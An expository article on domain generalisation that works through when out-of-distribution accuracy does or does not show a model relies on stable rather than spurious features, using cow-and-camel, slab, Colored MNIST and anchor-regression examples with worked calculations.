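# Choosing domain generalisation models by out-of-distribution accuracy, and when it misleads about stable features

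## Domains, stable features and the choice between trained models

Domain generalisation is the area of machine learning concerned with models that must work on data unlike their training data. A hospital may want to use a classifier trained on another hospital's scans, or a self-driving car may encounter weather absent from its training data. Researchers usually compare candidate models by measuring their accuracy on data held out of training. This accuracy helps predict performance on similar data. Many researchers also take it as a sign that the model has learned the features that matter for the task and ignored the accidental ones. That inference is sound for only some held-out data.

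*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training photographs stand on green pasture and most of the camels stand on sand, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green backgrounds "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

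Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on images from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. The classifier misidentified 19.06% of the animal images from locations it had trained on and 41.04% of those from new locations in the same region. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones. Something the classifier relied on had therefore changed between locations, but the drop in accuracy alone does not show that it was the background.

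A domain (often called an "environment" in the literature) is one data distribution among several that share a task, such as one camera location, one hospital or one style of drawing. Source domains supply the training data, and a target domain is an unseen domain where the model must work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, stress that no target data is available during training, not even unlabelled examples, which separates domain generalisation from the easier problem of domain adaptation.

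In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the source domains. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a domain not used in training, and it means little unless the domain is named. Worst-domain accuracy is the lowest accuracy over a stated set of domains. Some papers, including *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021), use "OOD accuracy" for the worst-domain figure, which can be confusing because a model can do well on one held-out domain and terribly on the worst one.

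The ordinary way to train on several source domains is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the predictor $f$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over all $n$ source examples pooled together:

$$\hat f_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell\big(f(x_i^d),\, y_i^d\big)$$

Here $d$ runs over the source domains and $n_d$ is the number of examples from domain $d$. The formula does not distinguish grass from cow, so any feature that lowers the average loss helps, whether or not it will still help in other domains.

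### What makes a feature stable

Let $\Phi(x)$ stand for whatever a model extracts from an input $x$: the outline of the animal, the colour of the ground, or some mixture. The extracted feature is stable over a set of domains $\mathcal{D}$ if its relation to the label $y$ is the same in all of them:

$$P_d\big(y \mid \Phi(x)=h\big) = P_{d'}\big(y \mid \Phi(x)=h\big) \quad \text{for all } d, d' \in \mathcal{D}$$

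and for every value $h$ that occurs in both domains. A spurious feature predicts the label in the source domains, but its relation to the label changes between domains.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the cow example, 80% of the cows in one source domain and 90% of those in a second stand on green pasture. If camels stand on sand at the same rates and the two animals are equally common, an animal on a green background is a cow with probability 0.8 in the first domain and 0.9 in the second. The background is strongly linked to the label in both domains, but it fails the condition because the probability changes between them. The shape of the animal plausibly passes.

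Their paper states the condition slightly differently, in terms of the average label given the feature. The two forms agree for a yes-or-no label, but theirs is weaker for a numerical one, as their example shows. A cause $X_1$ produces $Y$ by adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$ by adding noise of variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every domain, even though the spread of $Y$ around $X_1$ changes with $\sigma^2$. Regressing on both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is about 0.91 where $\sigma^2=10$ and 0.95 where $\sigma^2=20$. The second regression fits better in the source domains, but its error is enormous in a domain where some outside influence sets $X_2$ to a million. A predictor that uses no features is also invariant in this example but nearly useless, so stability is worth having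 only in a feature that also predicts the label.

Other authors call the same pair core and non-core, content and style, or causal and non-causal factors. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tabulates these terms. In its model, two hidden factors generate each image, but only the core factor generates the label. It does so in the same way in every domain, while the correlation between the two factors varies. Under these assumptions, the causal factor is also the stable one. In general the two can differ, because stability depends on probabilities over a particular list of domains, and a non-causal feature counts as stable if its relationship to the label stays the same across that list.

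Whether a feature counts as stable depends on which domains are listed. If both source countries had photographed 90% of their cows on grass, the background would satisfy the condition exactly over the sources, but fail it once a beach was added. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, define a stable representation over the training domains only, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues want invariance over all domains that could arise, including hypothetical ones. Ye and colleagues connect the two by explicitly assuming that whatever is invariant across the observed domains is invariant across all of them, and add that without this assumption one can only collect more domains. Later work on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every source domain at once,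 depends on the same assumption. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains, for text classifiers, that IRM can succeed only where the spurious correlations vary among the training domains.

Whether a feature counts as stable can depend on how the data is divided into domains, so a claim that a model "uses stable features" is incomplete unless it specifies the domains. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) points out that if every photograph is its own domain, the first country's pictures are enough to reject grass as a stable feature, since one in five of the cows is not standing on it. Under this stricter rule, however, a few images labelled "cow" with no cow in them would also count against the features of real cows.

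### Why one has to choose at all

A training method can produce many different models. The result depends on the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. It also depends on the random seed, which determines the network's starting values, and on which checkpoint, or intermediate state of training, is kept. The choice between these models matters because models with good accuracy on the source domains can behave differently on other domains.

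In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data can differ much more on shifted data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies' accuracy was 75.9% ± 0.11. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, their mean accuracy was 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, more than twenty times the spread on the clean images. A copy's rank on the clean images did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated ones.

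A language experiment in the same paper examines features more directly. The researchers trained copies of the language model BERT, differing only in their random seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. The copies' ratings correlated about equally well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then measured how closely each copy's association of professions with women or men followed US employment statistics. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so copies with about the same accuracy relied on a gender shortcut to very different degrees.

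D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from an older explanation of the cow problem, and the difference affects what selection can achieve. In the older account, the background carries information that the shape lacks, so the model with the best source accuracy must use the background, and selecting on source accuracy will yield a landscape detector. In their account, the shape is enough, so a good stable model is among the candidates, but source accuracy does not distinguish it from a model that doesn't use the shape.

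Checkpoints still often nearly tie on source accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, saved 51 checkpoints from each of 540 training runs, across five training methods and three image benchmarks. In 391 of the runs, more than one checkpoint was within half a percentage point of the best source accuracy. Replacing the top checkpoint with one from this near-tied group, chosen for the quality of its probabilities, lowered target accuracy by at least one point in 76 runs, although the average hardly changed. Hyperparameter selection has a similar problem. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared two rules for picking one of the same 64 configurations using source data alone. The second rule's choice did 2.7 points better on one target and 4.3 points worse on another. One hyperparameter,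 the learning rate, also has a reported link to feature use (*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, 2025).

Liu and colleagues give a short proof that no rule using only the source data can pick the better checkpoint for every possible target. If two checkpoints disagree about an input, one possible target contains only that input with the label the first checkpoint predicts, and another contains only that input with the label the second predicts. The source data are identical in both cases, so the rule makes the same choice, or the same random draw, and must sometimes be wrong. Selection therefore needs an assumption about the target or some data from it, which is why researchers turn to accuracy on a held-out domain.

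### Three aims behind one number

People use that held-out accuracy for at least three purposes. Some want accuracy on the one target where they expect to run the model. Others don't know where it will run and want high worst-domain accuracy across the many places it might. A third group wants a model that relies on stable features, perhaps because no list of targets is complete or because they are studying the features themselves.

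The model with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy can be one that ignores stable features. In an invented case, one model classifies cows and camels by shape and is right 82% of the time in every domain. A second model uses only the landscape, so its accuracy equals the share of animals that stand on their usual ground. The second model scores higher in any test domain where that share is above 82%.

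| Domain | Animals on usual ground | Landscape model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: first country | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Source: second country | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Target: neighbouring country | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| Target: upland farms | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Target: zoos | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| Target: animals moved for a film | 10% | 10% | 82% |

With equal numbers of pictures from the two sources, the landscape model has higher in-distribution accuracy than the shape model, 85% against 82%. A model with access to both cues would have the same problem. If the cues err independently, they conflict in 27.6% of source pictures, made up of 15.3% where the landscape is right and 12.3% where the shape is right, so the most accurate rule on the sources still follows the landscape when the cues conflict.

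The landscape model is six points more accurate in the neighbouring country, so it is the better choice for a buyer who will use it only there. Worst-domain accuracy depends on which domains are included. Over all four targets, the shape model wins on this measure, 82% against 10%, but over just the neighbouring country and the upland farms, the landscape model wins, 84% against 82%. The shape model is the better choice for anyone who wants stable features, whichever targets are included, even though accuracy on the first two targets favours the landscape model.

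Ye and colleagues found the same split between trained networks. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain, and held out each of three domains in turn. The ERM model beat the IRM model on every held-out domain, but the IRM model was consistently more accurate on the worst domain of the full range. Holding out more of the available domains would not have helped, because all three were alike in the respect that mattered. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) notes that nobody can compute the worst case over all domains from the training domains alone.

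Stable features are not always the proper goal. Ye and colleagues themselves make exceptions for cases where the varying features stay strongly tied to the label in every target, and for cases where the average over targets matters rather than the worst. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, go further and argue that domain-specific information is crucial to lowering error on the target. Both positions are compatible with the table, which rules out only treating higher accuracy on the neighbouring country as evidence about shape.

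Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their causal model, a predictor that depends only on the core factors and has the lowest possible source loss also has the lowest possible loss on any target whose core factors all occur in the source. The shape model above doesn't meet the second condition, because the landscape model does better on the sources. Choosing models by their out-of-distribution accuracy and then crediting them with stable features assumes the converse, but the theorem leaves open what high accuracy on a given target implies about the features a model uses.

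## How the size of the shift decides which model scores higher

A high score on a target can reveal different things about a model's features, depending on how far and in what way the target differs from the sources. Nobody knows exactly how well the background predicts the label in real photographs, so this is easier to study in constructed data, where the designer sets the strength of the spurious feature in each domain. Researchers often use two such datasets. In the slab data the spurious feature stops carrying information, and in Colored MNIST it can point to the wrong label. Both are simple enough that we can calculate by hand how an ideal model of each kind would score. The papers behind the datasets do not include these calculations, so the arithmetic below is new except where a figure is credited to a paper.

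### The slab data

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, adapted the slab data from an earlier test of whether neural networks prefer simple features. Each example has a yes-or-no label $y$ and two numbers. The first number is the linear feature. It normally lies between 0.1 and 1 for a positive label and between −1 and −0.1 for a negative one, so a single threshold at zero separates the classes. With probability $p$, however, the generator ignores the label and draws the number from a narrow band around zero:

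$$x_{\text{lin}} \sim \begin{cases} U(-0.1,\ 0.1) & \text{with probability } p \\ U(0.1,\ 1) \text{ if } y=1, \quad U(-1,\ -0.1) \text{ if } y=0 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

where $U(a,b)$ is the uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$.

The second number is the slab feature. Its range from −1 to 1 contains seven slabs, each 0.2 long with gaps of 0.1 between them, and the slabs alternate between the two labels. A model needs several thresholds to classify by this feature, which makes it harder to learn. The generator also flips the slab's label with probability 0.1, so the slab matches the correct label 90% of the time in every domain. The paper's wording could also mean that the flip changes the final label, but an ERM network could hardly have reached 100% on the source with $p=0$ if one label in ten contradicted both features.

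The domains differ only in $p$. The two sources have $p=0$ and $p=0.1$, and the target has $p=1$, with 1,000 points in each domain. Mahajan and colleagues kept the same sources in their later paper on privacy but used two other targets, one near ($p=0.2$) and one far ($p=0.9$).

Consider three ideal models, with the two labels equally common:

- A linear-only model is always right when the linear feature is informative and guesses otherwise, so its accuracy is $(1-p) + p/2 = 1 - p/2$.
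- A slab-only model has an accuracy of 0.9 in every domain.
- A combined model uses the linear feature when it lies outside the narrow band and the slab when it does not, so its accuracy is $(1-p) + 0.9p = 1 - 0.1p$.

| $p$ | Use of the domain | Linear-only | Slab-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | source | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1 | source | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.2 | near target | 90% | 90% | 98% |
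| 0.9 | far target | 55% | 90% | 91% |
| 1 | fully randomised target | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The linear-only and slab-only models tie at $p=0.2$. This is the crossover shift, the strength of shift at which a model using the spurious feature and a model using only the stable one are equally accurate. On any target with a smaller $p$, someone choosing by out-of-distribution accuracy would pick the model that ignores the stable feature. The near target in the privacy paper is at this crossover, so accuracy there cannot distinguish the two models.

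The noise in the slab sets the crossover point. If the generator flipped the slab's label with probability $\eta$ instead of 0.1, the slab-only model would score $1-\eta$, and the two models would tie where $1 - p/2 = 1 - \eta$, or $p = 2\eta$. With no slab noise, they would tie at $p=0$ and the linear-only model would score lower at any larger $p$. With 25% noise, the linear-only model would score higher on every target with $p$ below 0.5.

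The combined model never scores below the slab-only model, and they tie at $p=1$, where the linear feature carries no information. From their trained networks, Mahajan and colleagues concluded that out-of-distribution accuracy reflects stable features only when the target has an extreme shift. The table supports this for a model that relies on the linear feature alone, but not for one that uses both features. On the far target, the combined model scores a point higher than the slab-only model, although it follows the linear feature whenever it can. Trained ERM networks fell well short of 90% on the fully randomised target, so they had not learned the combined rule. However, nothing in the data prevents a better learner from finding it.

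Randomisation does not harm the combined model because, with this generator, the value of the linear feature shows whether it has been corrupted. Whatever $p$ is, a value above 0.1 means a positive label, a value below −0.1 means a negative one, and a value in between means even odds. Only the frequency of these values changes with $p$, so the linear feature is stable by the definition given earlier. Its sign, which is all that a threshold at zero uses, is not stable, because it agrees with the label with probability $1-p/2$. The same feature can therefore be stable or spurious depending on how a model uses it. The combined model uses it in the stable way and is the most accurate possible model in every one of these domains.

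If the generator instead drew its corrupted values at random from the two outer ranges, they would look like informative ones. The linear feature would then be right 97.5% of the time over the two sources and the slab 90%, so the most accurate rule on the sources would follow the linear feature whenever the two features disagreed. That rule's accuracy would drop to 50% at $p=1$. A fully randomised target can therefore expose reliance on a spurious feature, but only if the feature's corrupted values are indistinguishable from informative ones.

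Reversing linear values can put the combined model behind the slab-only model even with the original generator. If a target puts a share $q$ of the linear values on the wrong side of zero, the linear-only and combined models both score $1-q$, because no value falls in the narrow band that the combined model needs to detect the shift. Both score below the slab-only model once $q$ exceeds 0.1, and score zero when every value is reversed. Reversing 20% of the values would put the combined model ten points behind the slab-only model, whereas complete randomisation leaves them level.

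### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST so that the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test domain. They give images of handwritten digits a preliminary label of 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9. They then flip each label with probability 0.25, so a model that recognises every digit correctly is still only 75% accurate. They colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with probability $e$. The two source domains have $e=0.1$ and $e=0.2$, and the test domain has $e=0.9$, so colour usually indicates the wrong label there.

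An ideal shape-only model scores 0.75 in every domain and a colour-only model scores $1-e$. Most models will lie between the two. If a model follows colour on a share $r$ of the images, chosen without regard to their content, and shape on the rest, its accuracy is

$$\text{acc}(r,e) = (1-r)\times 0.75 + r\,(1-e) = 0.75 + r\,(0.25 - e).$$

Every increase in the use of colour raises accuracy when $e$ is below 0.25 and lowers it when $e$ is above 0.25, so the sign of $0.25-e$ determines which model ranks higher. Ye and colleagues give the same threshold and a second one at 0.75, above which colour is again a better guide than shape, but in the opposite direction. A model trained on the sources does not benefit from this because it has learned the original direction.

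| Share of images on which the model follows colour | $e=0.1$ | $e=0.2$ | $e=0.25$ | $e=0.3$ | $e=0.5$ | $e=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shape only) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 76% | 75% | 74% | 70% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 75% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 (colour only) | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 50% | 10% |

These differences come only from images on which colour and shape disagree. On those images, colour is right 75% of the time at $e=0.1$, 57% at $e=0.2$ and less than 4% at $e=0.9$. A model that relies on colour over shape therefore scores higher on both sources and on any target that resembles them.

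Even past the crossover, the gap between two models can be too small to detect reliably. At $e=0.3$, a model that follows colour on half the images scores 2.5 points below the shape-only model. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/1000}$, or about 1.4 points. If each model has its own 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same images reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points, but the gap is still less than two standard errors. At $e=0.9$, the same models differ by 32.5 points, more than 15 standard errors. With separate test sets, a gap of two standard errors requires about 2,500 images per model at $e=0.3$ but only 17 at $e=0.9$.

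Changing the target can change which of two trained networks scores higher. At $e=0.9$, Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network scored 17.1% and their IRM network 66.9%. Under the formula, which ignores any other source of error, these scores correspond to following colour on about 89% and 12% of the images. With those shares, the same networks would score 70.5% and 74.4% on a target with $e=0.3$, a gap of about 4 points instead of 50. At $e=0.2$ they would score 79.5% and 75.6%, putting the ERM network ahead.

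Differences between training runs add to the problem. The IRM network's test-domain accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over ten runs, as large as the effect of following colour on half the images at $e=0.3$. Imperfect learning also moves the crossover. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on greyscale copies of the images. This network cannot use colour, so it serves as a stable-only reference model. It scored 73.0% in the test domain, two points below the ceiling, so a colour-only model would tie with it at $e=0.27$ instead of 0.25. More generally, the crossover lies where the spurious feature's accuracy has fallen to that of the stable-only model, whether label noise or poor learning limits that model's accuracy. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the crossover was at 82%, the shape model's accuracy.

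Ye and colleagues tested targets on both sides of the crossover. They trained on domains with $e=0$ and $e=0.1$, using IRM and the related method REx, which penalises differences in loss between the source domains. They tried five penalty strengths from 0 to 1,000, with 500 runs at each. Stronger penalties raised worst-domain accuracy but lowered accuracy on a target with $e=0.2$, so the ranking by target accuracy was exactly the reverse, as the formula predicts.

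At $e=0.3$ the ranking was still partly reversed, which the formula does not predict. Someone choosing by accuracy on that target might well have picked a penalty of 50, although those models did worse than random guessing on their worst domain. If colour is always wrong in that domain, a score below 50% means the model followed colour on more than a third of the images. By the formula, following colour on a third of the images lowers accuracy by only 1.7 points at $e=0.3$, so a small advantage elsewhere could outweigh it. Strong penalties may have made the networks worse at reading digits, which would move the crossover above 0.3. Networks may also have used colour mainly on digits that were hard to read, where using it lowers accuracy less than the formula assumes. Ye and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations.

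One explanation for why out-of-distribution accuracy can mislead about stable features is that the test domain may be far from the model's worst domain. A model that recognises cows by green backgrounds does worst in the desert, and grassland, woods and forest are all far from that.

### Noise and reversal

In both datasets, the misleading range exists because the stable feature does not predict the label perfectly. If the stable-only model has error rate $\eta$ and the spurious feature points to the wrong label at rate $e$ in the target, a model that follows the spurious feature on a share $r$ of inputs gains $r(\eta - e)$ in accuracy over the stable-only model. When $\eta = 0$, no gain is possible. When the label is hard to predict from stable features, as with many medical outcomes, $\eta$ is large, so a spurious feature can still help after a large shift. In these tasks, people are most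 tempted to use every predictive feature, and high accuracy is least informative about which features a model uses.

The formula also shows why reversal separates models more than randomisation does. A fully randomised feature with two values is wrong half the time, so relying on it lowers accuracy by $r(0.5-\eta)$. A fully reversed feature is always wrong, so relying on it lowers accuracy by $r(1-\eta)$. With $\eta=0.25$, as in Colored MNIST, the drop is three times as large under reversal as under randomisation. With $\eta=0.4$ it is six times as large, because a randomised spurious feature is then only slightly less accurate than the stable one. Reversal is therefore useful in a benchmark built to reveal spurious features, even if few real deployments would reverse a correlation completely.

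A target that reveals the features well may be a poor guide to the accuracy a user will get. As with the cows and camels, the model with the best worst-case accuracy depends on which targets can occur. If $e$ never exceeds 0.2, the colour-only model is at least 80% accurate and the shape-only model 75%, but if $e$ can reach 0.3, the colour-only model's worst-case accuracy falls to 70%. Because accuracy changes linearly with $r$, the best worst-case choice in this family switches from all colour to all shape as the upper bound on $e$ passes 0.25. In regression, where large errors are penalised disproportionately, the best choice is usually between these extremes.

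### Anchor regression and shifts of limited strength

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, worked out this intermediate case. They argue that a causal model's guarantee against arbitrarily large shifts is usually too conservative, because real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large. Their method predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$ with coefficients $b$. It also requires an anchor $A$, a variable that affects the system from outside, such as an indicator of which hospital or experimental batch the data came from. The method needs the anchor only during training. It chooses

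$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big],$$

where $P_A$ picks out the part of the prediction error that a linear function of the anchor can predict, and $\mathrm{Id}-P_A$ leaves the rest.

The objective is easier to read when the anchor is a list of domains, as Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes it:

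$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b \; \sum_{d} w_d\, \sigma_d^2(b) + \gamma \sum_{d} w_d\, \mu_d(b)^2.$$

Here $w_d$ is the weight of domain $d$ in the training data, $\mu_d(b)$ is the model's average error in that domain and $\sigma_d^2(b)$ is the variance of its errors there. A model that predicts systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another has values of $\mu_d$ far from zero. With $\gamma=1$ the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is ERM with squared loss. Raising $\gamma$ penalises systematic errors within domains more heavily. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method becomes two-stage least squares, which economists use to estimate causal effects from outside sources of variation.

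Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the penalised objective equals the worst mean squared error over a set of shifted distributions. The shifts are in the directions that the anchor already causes in training, and $\gamma$ limits their size. When there is one such direction, the limit is $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the typical size of the training shifts. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means assuming how much stronger future shifts might be than those in training.

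Their worked example has one feature and a hidden variable $H$ that affects both the feature and the outcome:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$ and the two noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1. A larger coefficient predicts better in training because $X$ and $H$ tend to be high together, and $H$ also raises $Y$. But if something outside the system raises $X$, $H$ does not rise with it, and the larger coefficient makes the prediction of $Y$ too high. Any excess over 1 therefore relies on an unstable association.

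Now replace $A$ by a fixed shift of size $t$. The prediction error is $(1-b)t + (3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$, and its mean square is

$$\text{MSE}(b,t) = (1-b)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1.$$

Setting $t^2=\gamma$ and minimising over $b$ gives $b^\gamma = 1 + 2/(\gamma+2)$. This formula reproduces the paper's coefficients of 2 for $\gamma=0$, about 1.66 for least squares and 1 for the causal limit. It also gives 1.29 for $\gamma=5$, the setting the paper compares with those three cases.

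| Model | Coefficient | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=1.8$ | $t=\sqrt5$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0$ | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.29 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| Causal ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The entries are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The causal model has the same error under every shift, but least squares is more accurate until the shift reaches twice its training size. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ remains more accurate than the causal model up to a shift of $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5. For any $\gamma$, anchor regression and the causal model have equal errors at $t=\sqrt{2\gamma+2}$.

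The excess coefficient $2/(\gamma+2)$ shrinks as $\gamma$ grows but stays above zero for every finite $\gamma$. So in this example, whenever the shift is bounded, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error keeps some of the unstable association. Someone who expects shifts of up to $\sqrt5$ is right to pick the model with coefficient 1.29 over the causal one, but would be wrong to infer from its lower error that 1.29 is the causal coefficient. The unstable association should disappear entirely only if the shift could be of any size, as in the earlier regression example, where an outside influence set a feature to a million.

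This defence of unstable features depends on knowing the direction of the shift as well as its size. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a second example, in which the shift acts on the hidden variable $H$ instead of the feature $X$, and the causal coefficient does worse than least squares and anchor regression at every strength of shift. The causal model is robust only to certain kinds of shift, such as interventions on $X$. A change in $H$ also moves $Y$ directly, and a model that uses $X$ partly as a clue to $H$ can follow some of that movement.

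Shifts may also occur in directions absent from the training data. *Anchor regression* offers no guarantee against these, because increasing $\gamma$ only allows for larger shifts in the directions seen in training. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) treats them as a separate case, in which the training data only partly determine the worst-case error.

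Rare shifts cause a different problem, which Londschien illustrates with two features. In 90% of the training data, the shifts have size 1 along the first feature, and in the other 10% they have size 3 along the second. The squared shift averages 0.9 in both directions over the training data, so the protected region is a circle. Expanding the circle to cover the rare shifts requires $\gamma=10$, which also protects against shifts of size 3 along the first feature, where training contained nothing larger than 1. This unneeded protection reduces the model's accuracy in the common domains. Londschien's alternative applies the penalty to the average over the worst fraction of domains instead of all of them. With a fraction of 10%, the region covers the rare shifts at $\gamma=1$.

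Hospital data give some evidence that the trade-off matters outside constructed examples. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applied linear and nonlinear versions of anchor regression to patient records from several hospital datasets, with tasks such as predicting a blood measure of kidney function 24 hours ahead. The researchers measured improvements by how many patients a model trained only at the target hospital would need to perform as well. In the datasets with the largest gains, matching the anchor methods took around twice as many patients. The gains were concentrated in the hospitals that differed most from the training data, where a penalty on systematic errors between domains should help.

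## How ERM, IRM and matching methods come to use stable or spurious features

Anchor regression penalises systematic errors that differ between domains. Most domain generalisation methods for neural networks also add a penalty to the average source loss. Depending on the method, the penalty compares the best classifier for each domain, the size of the loss, the distribution of the features, or individual pairs of examples across the source domains. A method does not penalise a spurious feature if the feature matches across the source domains on whatever the method compares.

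Most of these penalties are easy to calculate on a simplified version of Colored MNIST. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) replaces each image with two numbers, $x_1$ for the digit's shape and $x_2$ for its colour. Both numbers and the label $y$ are either 1 or −1. As in Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label on 25% of images in every domain, while colour disagrees on 10% in one source domain and 20% in the other. The loss is half the squared difference between the model's output and the label, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. The calculations below on this two-number version are new unless an author is named.

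### ERM and simple features

With this loss, the best output for each combination of shape and colour is the average label of the pooled source images with that combination. Kamath and colleagues report an output of 0.89 when both features indicate 1, and −0.31 when shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1. The ERM model therefore uses both features, but its predicted class always follows colour, and shape only changes its confidence. In the reversed test domain, it is wrong on 90% of images.

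Giving the source domains different weights would not stop the best predictor from following colour, because in any mixture of these two sources, colour is wrong on at most 20% of images and shape on 25%. The same applies to minimising the highest source loss, which Arjovsky and colleagues prove amounts, under technical conditions, to minimising some weighted average of the source losses.

ERM can also use a spurious feature when the stable one predicts just as well. Arjovsky and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is a million times a combination of its causes, and an effect of the outcome is a million times larger than the outcome. Because there are fewer examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. The coefficients must be around a million to predict from the causes, but only around a millionth to predict from the effect. Gradient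 descent tends towards the solution with smaller coefficients, which uses the effect.

This tendency is called simplicity bias. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that it affects networks trained on the slab data to give each class the same distribution of features in every source domain. Such a network may learn the linear feature first because it is the simpler one, and then keep it because it satisfies the matching requirement. They did not test this order of learning directly.

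### IRM's ideal and its practical penalty

IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that takes the representation as input. The ideal problem has two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{d} R_d(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_d(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every source domain } d,$$

where $R_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$. The constraint means that nobody could improve the classifier in any source domain by refitting it there.

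Colour fails this test because the best outputs from a representation containing only colour are ±0.8 in the first source and ±0.6 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. With only shape, the best outputs are ±0.5 in both sources, which satisfies the constraint. A model that always outputs zero also satisfies it, but its loss is 0.5 in each source, against 0.375 for shape, so the outer minimisation favours shape.

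Solving the ideal problem for a neural network would mean refitting a classifier in every domain for each candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the classifier as multiplication by 1 and penalise the model if a different multiplier would lower the loss in some domain:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{d} \Big[ R_d(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1} R_d(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

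This version is called IRMv1. For a colour-only model with outputs of ±0.7, slightly larger outputs would reduce the loss on the first source and slightly smaller ones would reduce it on the second. The gradients are therefore −0.07 and 0.07, and their squares add up to 0.0098. The shape-only model has no penalty, but its total source loss is 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the colour-only model. The shape-only model therefore has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 24. With a weaker penalty, the method keeps the spurious feature for the same reason as ERM.

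In Arjovsky and colleagues' original experiment of 2019, with real digit images, IRM's higher accuracy in the test domain came at a cost on the sources:

| Model | Source domains | Reversed test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal shape-only model | 75% | 75% |

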